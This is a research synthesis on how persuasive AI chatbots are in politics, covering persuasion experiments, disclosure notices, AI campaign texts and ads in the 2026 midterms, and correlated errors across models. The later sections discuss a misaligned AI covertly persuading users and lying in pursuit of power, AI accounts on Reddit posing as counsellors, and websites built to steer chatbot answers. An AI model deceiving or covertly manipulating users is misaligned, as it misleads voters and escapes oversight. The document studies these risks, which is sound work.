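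The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, including six or seven inaccurate ones that an informed critic could correct.

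The false claims do not seem to explain why people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model starts making things up when it runs out of accurate evidence.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

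Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with the kind of message that campaigns already use. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30-to-60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college tuition. Others discussed the proposal with one of four AI models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

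On a second issue, the chatbots persuaded a net 13.6% of people to stop supporting a higher minimum wage. A technical fault had left the human video blank, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points, after adjusting for differences between the two samples.

The chatbots had much more time to make their case. They typically wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges, while a person speaking at a normal pace might say 75 to 150 words in a video of that length. In the 2025 British experiments, talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The chatbots were also about 50% more persuasive than the immigration video, so their longer, interactive format might explain the whole difference.

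*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Chen and colleagues' findings about facts also differ from the British results. They used the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall benefit. In a second experiment, in November 2025, the instruction seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from about 20 points to 11.

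Facts may still be necessary for persuasion, even if asking an AI for more of them doesn't always help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conspiracy beliefs, the AI became much less persuasive when it was told not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. An AI that supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was told to persuade. If a model already offers plenty of evidence, telling it to add more may make little difference.

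### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), over 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times as large as the effects of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

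Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, in a smaller experiment with about 500 people.

This order broadly fits the explanation that people are harder to persuade about subjects they already know well, such as Trump. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were easiest to persuade. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to countries or types of election, so other differences could explain the gaps.

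Both sides were campaigning as usual during these experiments, so the experiments measure only a marginal effect, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassing studies do. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This may have made some of them wary.

### Chatbots and skilled humans

A human persuader can do better than a short video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave humans and AIs the same task of persuading one listener by text. They ran four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They randomly assigned listeners to a human persuader, a persuasive AI or an AI that talked about something non-political, and did not tell them whether their partner was human.

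The first three studies covered ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders came from several groups:

- The first study used 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.
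- For the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place.
- The third study used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

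The effects in the table are relative to the non-political conversation, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the second study alone, while the other rows use the AI's average across all three studies, about 12.9 points. The uncoached debaters trailed the AI in their own study by 6.0 points. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement could be due to chance. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points short of the AI's average in the first two studies.

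The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the second study limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

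The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims had larger effects. In *Just the Facts*, roughly halving the length of the AI's replies did not make them detectably less persuasive, but it removed only about a third of the claims, while the limits on speed and length removed two-thirds.

Human campaigners might also do better outside the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers. Everyone was talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than any of these groups.

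Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. An opponent who pointed out the errors would therefore tell most listeners something new.

### When both sides address the same person

The humans and the AIs in these studies spoke to different listeners, and neither had to answer the other. The results compare two persuaders without rivals, so they don't show who would win if both addressed the same person.

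If opposing effects added together, a capable human debater arguing against the AI would cancel 8.3 of its 12.9 points, or almost two-thirds, leaving a net effect of 4.6 points in the AI's favor. The real net effect could be lower, because a debater who exposed false claims could also damage the rest of the AI's case, as the corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments probably did. It could also be higher, because an AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation may leave a human time to answer only a few of them.

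Two equally persuasive AIs might cancel each other out, but this too is a guess, because no 2026 study seems to have had two AIs argue opposite sides of a political issue to the same person. The closest experiments are on AI debate, such as the one by Rahman and colleagues on COVID-19, which measured whether a second AI made people more accurate. Accuracy can't be measured in the same way on a question such as how high taxes should be, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

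### Donations and petitions

In their fourth study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether the AI could also get people to give away money. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or the AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

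Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on whether people would sign petitions, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They recruited 14,779 British adults and used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and signed. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

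The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the best at getting signatures. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue produced one of the largest changes in opinion but the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from an AI that could choose among seven techniques, including emotional appeals and helping people plan how they would act.

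Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Much of the effect on signing therefore came from mobilizing supporters rather than changing minds. A persuader seeking signatures or donations could gain a lot from people who already agree with it, even if it can't convince its opponents.

These actions were easy to take. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than giving up a monthly sum or voting for another party, and the researchers also paid people to have the conversations.

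### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the US presidential experiment, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) also found effects a month after Americans had discussed the war in Ukraine with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues' comparison with videos measured only the immediate effect.

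The longest follow-up is in the comparison with skilled humans, where Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. Among these listeners, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This reduced the AI's lead to 1.5 points. A second donation test, about four and a half months after the first, found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

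The 1.9-point estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but it suggests that the effect fades more slowly over time. If the effect had kept shrinking as fast as GPT-4o's did in its first month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern in presidential advertising.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this protects people from persuasion. Just before the rule took effect, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone talked to the same chatbot but saw one of three things on the screen.

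| What people saw | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI.

The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim. This notice cut the effect in half. People who saw it reported arguing against the chatbot more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

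The notice is a partial substitute for an opponent. It contained no arguments against the policy, yet it removed nearly 7 points, about as much as a professional canvasser gained in the human comparison. The two studies used different issues and AI models, so the comparison is rough. Unlike an opponent, a notice can't supply facts the chatbot left out, and listeners have to think of objections themselves.

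Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, so it can be misleading. It may also become less effective as people get used to it. And it would reveal little about an AI with no instructions to persuade, although *Just the Facts* found that such an AI can change beliefs just as much.

A rival can warn people about a chatbot without its operator's help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% and lowered the share of people who completely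 gave up the mistaken belief from 34% to 22%.

People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus and had been told to be truthful, so in this experiment the warning mainly helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong.

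## What limits an AI persuader that nobody is answering

An AI can persuade only the people who talk to it about the subject. In experiments, researchers pay people to have those conversations. In ordinary life, few voters answer a campaign's chatbot. A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks, but only when the subject came up, hardly changed anyone's mind. So an AI persuader without rivals may still achieve little because its audience is so small.

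Its effect on a whole population is roughly the product of two numbers:

effect on everyone = share who have the conversation × average effect of a conversation

In most chatbot experiments, close to 100% of participants receive the message. In Zaller's terms, the researchers have ensured reception, so the results measure only acceptance. Losing a rival mainly makes acceptance easier and does much less for reception, as the Venezuelan government found when viewers with cable switched away from its compulsory broadcasts.

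### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

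| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Neither kind of chat included a rival, yet the covert chatbot had almost no effect and the other kind had a large effect. The absence of a rival was therefore not enough to make the covert chatbot persuasive. Stubborn users can't explain its failure either, because people were randomly assigned to the treatments.

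The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimated effect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the estimate more precise, but even without that adjustment, the top of the plausible range is about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

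The average effect fits two main explanations. Users may seldom have raised the policy, so most never heard the arguments. If a covert argument worked as well as an open one, the result would mean that only about one user in ten had heard it. Or the subject may have come up often, but the arguments may have been weak because the chatbot had to fit them into answers to other questions. The effects of the covert arguments probably also faded, widening the gap, since some of those arguments were weeks old by the end, while the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use.

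How much a more determined persuader could achieve depends on which explanation is right. If users rarely raised the subject, a chatbot that steered conversations towards it might have a much larger effect, although users might notice and object. If the covert arguments were weak, making them more often would help less.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap between ordinary and deliberately persuasive chats. Models told to argue for a side moved people towards it. When the same models only gave information, any political leaning they had did not noticeably affect people's opinions. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

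This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which an AI changed beliefs without being told to persuade. But that study was about conspiracy theories, most of which are false, so an accurate account of the evidence will usually count against them. On a question such as how high taxes should be, accurate information can support either side, so an AI probably has to select it deliberately to move people in one direction.

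Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to apply the 21-point effect to everyone who uses a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about people who raise the subject themselves.

### How many voters answer an AI's texts

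A growing number of campaigns used chatbots to try to start such conversations by text message before the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A campaign gives the chatbot approved material and instructions, and the chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Some campaigns mainly wanted to learn what voters cared about, while others also tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who used a chatbot while running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS that he was personally "pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

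*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, by the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026), cites one campaign's report to CBS that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 1,700 of every 100,000 people targeted would reply, and 170 to 340 would continue for at least an hour. Even an hour of texting may consist of only a few short messages.

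If all 1,700 had a full conversation, and it worked as well as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or 0.36 points across the whole list. This is within the range that Kalla and Broockman think possible for ordinary campaign contact near a general election. The estimate is probably too high, because many replies are likely to be brief, some will come from people who already support the candidate, and party loyalty makes a vote harder to change than an opinion on a policy.

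By the same arithmetic, the campaign would gain little from its opponent's silence. If the opponent's messages had been halving the effect of each conversation, removing them would raise the gain from 0.36 points to about 0.7. Getting 5% of voters to reply would raise it to about 1 point, even with the opponent still campaigning.

Human campaigners also get low response rates to their texts, but the use of AI may put some voters off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. It reports a penalty for attempting to persuade and another for using AI. Imagined contact is weak evidence of how people treat real messages, but a campaign that annoys voters with its first text won't get to make its best arguments to them.

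### What it costs to persuade one voter

A persuader can make up for a low response rate by contacting more people, so the cost of contacting them matters. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of arranging a conversation divided by the share of conversations that change someone's mind. If a conversation costs $5 to arrange and one in ten changes someone's mind, each persuaded voter costs $50.

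*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading one voter, using two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaigning. The estimate accounts for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Felix Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) reports the cost as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, a $1 million budget would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it.

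That saving is useful but small for a technology that can write persuasive text almost for free. Most of the remaining cost is presumably in reaching people, which AI has not made much cheaper.

The estimates are from May 2025, and newer models outperformed campaign advertisements in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments. If a newer model persuaded one and a half times as many people per conversation, and reaching people cost the same, the cost per person persuaded would fall to between $32 and $50.

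But persuasion fades, which raises the cost of lasting changes in opinion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on British policy opinions remained after a month. At that rate, a campaign that paid $48 to $75 to persuade someone in early October would have paid $120 to $190 for each person still persuaded in early November. The $100 cost for traditional methods would also rise, so fading doesn't necessarily make AI the worse choice.

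### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Advertising has a much larger audience than text conversations, and in 2026 Republicans used AI in their advertisements far more than Democrats did. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads that used AI, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million by September, 83% of it from Republican candidates or groups that supported them. The project's October count was 220 ads, with 88% of the spending from Republican-affiliated sponsors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

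Andrew Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. Tadepalli says that Republicans did about 90% of this spending and then lost badly, and that the campaigns themselves acknowledged that the ads were not very effective.

Tadepalli also checks the polls for an effect. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the polls would have missed part of the change and Republicans should have done better than predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

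This is weak evidence that AI cannot persuade. Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $187 million spent on AI-made ads was less than 3% of the total. In the two weeks to 25 October, Democrats and their supporters accounted for 93% of the advertising money in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's, although they were well behind in Texas. Any benefit to Republicans from AI-made ads in Georgia and North Carolina would therefore have had to be visible despite a large Democratic advantage in advertising overall.

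The possible effect is also too small to find in a national result. Sides and colleagues estimated that an extra vote costs about $200 in a Senate race. At that price, the Republican share of spending on AI-made ads would have won about 840,000 votes, less than 1% of the more than 100 million cast in recent midterms. Without AI, the campaigns would probably have spent the money on ordinary ads and won most of those votes anyway. If AI made each ad 50% more effective, it would have added about 420,000 votes. A four-point polling error or a national mood against the president's party could easily hide a gain of that size.

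The ads also persuade differently from the conversations in the experiments. The Wesleyan Media Project counts any ad that campaigns generated or enhanced with AI, including ads with artificial images but an otherwise ordinary message. Such an ad can't answer a viewer's objection or supply a long list of facts. The project also misses many ads because federal law doesn't require a disclaimer. Of the spending it had identified by September, 78% went to ads without a disclaimer.

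The midterms therefore provide little evidence about what an AI persuader without rivals could do. They are evidence against the idea that campaigns could win simply by adding AI to their usual methods.

### The argument that attention is the limit

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks being persuasive is the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

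Tadepalli makes a similar argument and calls what happens in the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have volunteered for a long conversation full of information, whereas a canvasser has to start talking before the person shuts the door. They let the AI write whole paragraphs and treat it as a trustworthy source by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up don't hold their opinions very strongly.

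The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the part of this argument about attention. It shows that volunteers who readily change their minds in an open conversation may hardly change them at all when the AI has to wait for a chance to persuade them. The experiment was not designed to test whether volunteers hold weaker opinions than other people, since volunteers took part in every group.

Tadepalli's other evidence comes from covert influence campaigns on social media. In 2024 OpenAI published its first report on foreign operations that had used its models. The five operations had plenty of text but lacked an audience. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

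However, this list includes only operations that OpenAI caught. An operation that blended in well enough to find an audience might also have been harder to detect. The operations in that first report also used much weaker models than those of 2026, though better writing alone would not have brought them readers.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) also concludes, though more cautiously, that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch adds that persuasive ability is surprisingly difficult to measure, and defines it broadly to include capturing attention, building relationships and making a subject appealing to think about.

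On that definition, getting attention is partly a skill. Current experiments don't test this skill because the researchers supply the audience, so they could overstate what present AIs achieve and understate what a future one might do. An AI that was as good at starting conversations as it is at persuading people in them would be much less limited by attention. The response to AI campaign texts suggests that present systems are far from this.

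An AI that controlled a platform would not need to be good at arguing. Tadepalli's essay is about direct argument, so it leaves out cases in which an AI manipulates what a platform recommends. But whoever decides what appears in a feed or in search results already has people's attention, and may be able to influence them by choosing which of other people's messages they see.

### People who bring their own questions

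Many people also start conversations with AI themselves. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Ben Werdmuller, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 42% of American adults said they used AI to ask questions. *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays Reuters reporting that one in five likely voters planned to use AI to research a race. That is nearly 12 times the share who answered the campaign's AI texts.

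The difference in reach could outweigh a large difference in persuasiveness. Suppose a chatbot's answer changes only 2 in 100 votes among people who ask about a race. If a fifth of voters ask, the overall effect is 0.4 points. That is slightly more than the generous estimate for campaign texts, which assumed an effect of 21 in 100.

These people also raise the subject themselves, which avoids the problem that may have made the covert chatbot fail. They are probably most likely to ask about contests they know little about, such as a local judgeship or a complicated ballot measure, where campaigns persuade most easily. The chatbot's answer may be the only thing some of them read about the contest.

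Campaigns have noticed that they can influence what chatbots say about candidates. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, thinks candidates have more control over this than they realize. On the Republican side, the company Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages for Massachusetts candidate Mike Minogue and regularly comparing them with chatbots' answers. Reuters did not establish whether the campaign accepted the proposal.

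One man seems to have gone further. According to Werdmuller, he used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website meant to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude relied on established nonprofit voter guides at first but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

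The tests measured citations, which may not affect votes. A chatbot may cite a site only for the date of an election or the names on the ballot, and a reader may ignore a slanted description of a candidate. Rivals can also build their own sites, so the contest to influence chatbots' answers could become as two-sided as the contest for television viewers. The company that trains a chatbot has a stronger position because it can change the answers directly, and a rival cannot easily undo those changes with a website.

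Advice may also change what people do without changing much of what they believe. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and had a random subset talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged.

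The researchers arranged these conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have sought the advice. But it suggests that an AI could influence people's actions by answering practical questions, where people want guidance and have no position to defend. A study that measured only their opinions would miss most of this influence.

### Whether small effects accumulate

A persuader that talks to millions of people for years might not need a large effect on any of them. The one-point shift from eight weeks of covert argument would grow to 6.5 points in a year if it never faded and each additional eight weeks added another point.

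Fading makes this very unlikely. If the covert effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did, the total would level off at about 1.2 points. But in the longest follow-up of AI conversations, about 15% of the effect remained after ten months. If 15% of every eight-week gain lasted indefinitely, the total would rise by about one point a year, at least until the chatbot ran out of new arguments or people willing to change their minds.

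A campaign for one side would gain less than this. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each user already thought, so it pushed some people towards the policy and others away from it. A campaign for the policy could convert only users who opposed the policy. If they made up half of all users, a one-point effect among them would raise overall support by half a point.

Half a point would decide only a very close vote, and the estimate may not differ from zero. But a campaign has to pay each time it reaches an audience, whereas a chatbot that people already use every day can keep giving them slanted answers at almost no extra cost. Its users would also be hard to warn, because each would have seen only a few of these among hundreds of ordinary answers.

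## Would a misaligned AI meet effective opposition?

A chatbot that gives slanted answers has no rival in the conversation, but other companies sell competing models, journalists look for stories, and people who would lose from the AI's success have a reason to object. A misaligned AI would probably meet strong opposition if it openly tried to win over a whole country. It would meet much less if it needed to persuade only a few people in private, or if people checked its advice with a model that made the same mistakes.

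### Conversations that opponents cannot see

A rival campaign can see a television advertisement and answer it, but an AI's critics may never learn what it told someone in a private chat. If it told a million people different things, no single reply would cover them all. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments worked under much better conditions, because the correcting chatbot had a transcript.

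An AI's attempts to persuade people can go undetected even when its messages are public. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and give credit to comments that succeed. Linch reports that the accounts did better than about 98% of users, and that some of them pretended to have relevant experience, for example as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them, months after the experiment began. The backlash was so strong that the researchers abandoned the study.

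OpenAI had earlier ranked the same model at about the 78th percentile, based on contractors' ratings of written arguments. Linch suspects that experiments understate what AI can do, and considers the Reddit case more realistic because an AI trying to seize power would also lie. However, the forum's members had asked to hear opposing arguments, which few people do.

Critics can also question a chatbot themselves, as several groups did before the 2026 midterms. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) evaluated the accuracy and sources of chatbots' election answers and looked for gaps between languages. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

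If an AI slanted one answer in a thousand at random, a test of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one slanted answer. Recognizing it would be harder, because nearly 36% of the election answers in Forum AI's test contained a factual error, and a deliberate falsehood would look like another mistake. A test like this also misses anything an AI says only to particular users or only late in a long conversation.

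The company that runs the AI is better placed to notice, because it can usually search the conversations. But it has a commercial reason to keep quiet about what it finds.

### Checking one model with another

Someone who doubts an AI's advice can ask a different AI. This helps only if the second one would not make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies, so choosing models from different companies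 removed little of the overlap. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that two models are each right 80% of the time on questions like these. If their mistakes were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. An answer they agreed on would then be right only 91% of the time. The second opinion would still help, but when the models agreed, they would mislead the user 9% of the time instead of 2%.

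Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

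Some pairs of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which captures shared patterns in the text. On unrelated tests, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not bring a similar reduction. They did not test whether people would make better decisions by consulting the less similar models.

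*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined forecasts from three older models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If three forecasters sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they are all wrong by 70 points in the same direction, even if they worked independently. The human figures come from other research, which may have used questions without this problem.

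Human forecasters were much more accurate than the models on Spiro's questions. Spiro found no clear sign that the forecasters had picked up the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, though the test could easily have missed a small effect. Experienced people may therefore still be a more independent check than another AI.

Many users will not allow for the possibility that AI advisers share the same mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw two AI assessments from separate runs of the same model. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, but people followed it more often when the assessments agreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested panels of three and five AI advisers, also found that people relied on the AI more when the panel was unanimous. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but disagreement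 did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate.

### Similar opinions and different goals

Most models also express similar political opinions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer. The leading models of 19 families agreed with each other more (92.3%, where 100% means identical answers) than members of parliament from the same party did (88.6%). A model's country of origin made no clear difference. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while xAI's Grok leaned slightly conservative, though not by a statistically significant margin.

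Someone who asks several of these models about a political principle may therefore hear only one side. The theorem on competing AIs is less reassuring here because it assumes that the models' biases offset each other.

The models differed much more on concrete decisions. Barmettler also asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the public's choice 47 times and Grok 29 times, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18 proposals. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, including both progressive and conservative proposals.

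Shared mistakes and opinions also do not imply shared goals. If one company's model lies to people in pursuit of a goal it acquired by accident in training, another company's model has no reason to repeat the lie and may refute it easily. The studies of correlated errors tested ordinary mistakes, so they probably understate how useful a second model would be against deliberate deception. The danger is greater if both models acquired the same goal, which is most likely when they are copies of one model or when developers trained one on the other's output. A deceptive AI could also favour false claims that other models already tend to accept.

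### The Ballot Brief

A source can go unanswered even when everyone is free to answer it. One example is The Ballot Brief, a one-man website that chatbots often cited before the 2026 midterms. Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post investigated the site, and Werdmuller summarizes their investigation.

Ben Torres Ezrick, who controls the site, was most recently chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video platform that Werdmuller describes as far-right. The reporters found many mistakes on the site. It credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error to the newspaper. The site also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several members of the House the wrong committee positions.

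These errors look careless rather than slanted. But they reached voters through chatbots that many people trust, and the site's owner could have spread a political slant the same way.

Better sources existed, including nonprofit voter guides and official state election websites, but they had to compete with a site designed to be picked up by chatbots. In another test, States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39% of its responses and Google's AI in 56%. Asking a second chatbot would have been a poor check on the Ballot Brief, because that chatbot might have cited the same page.

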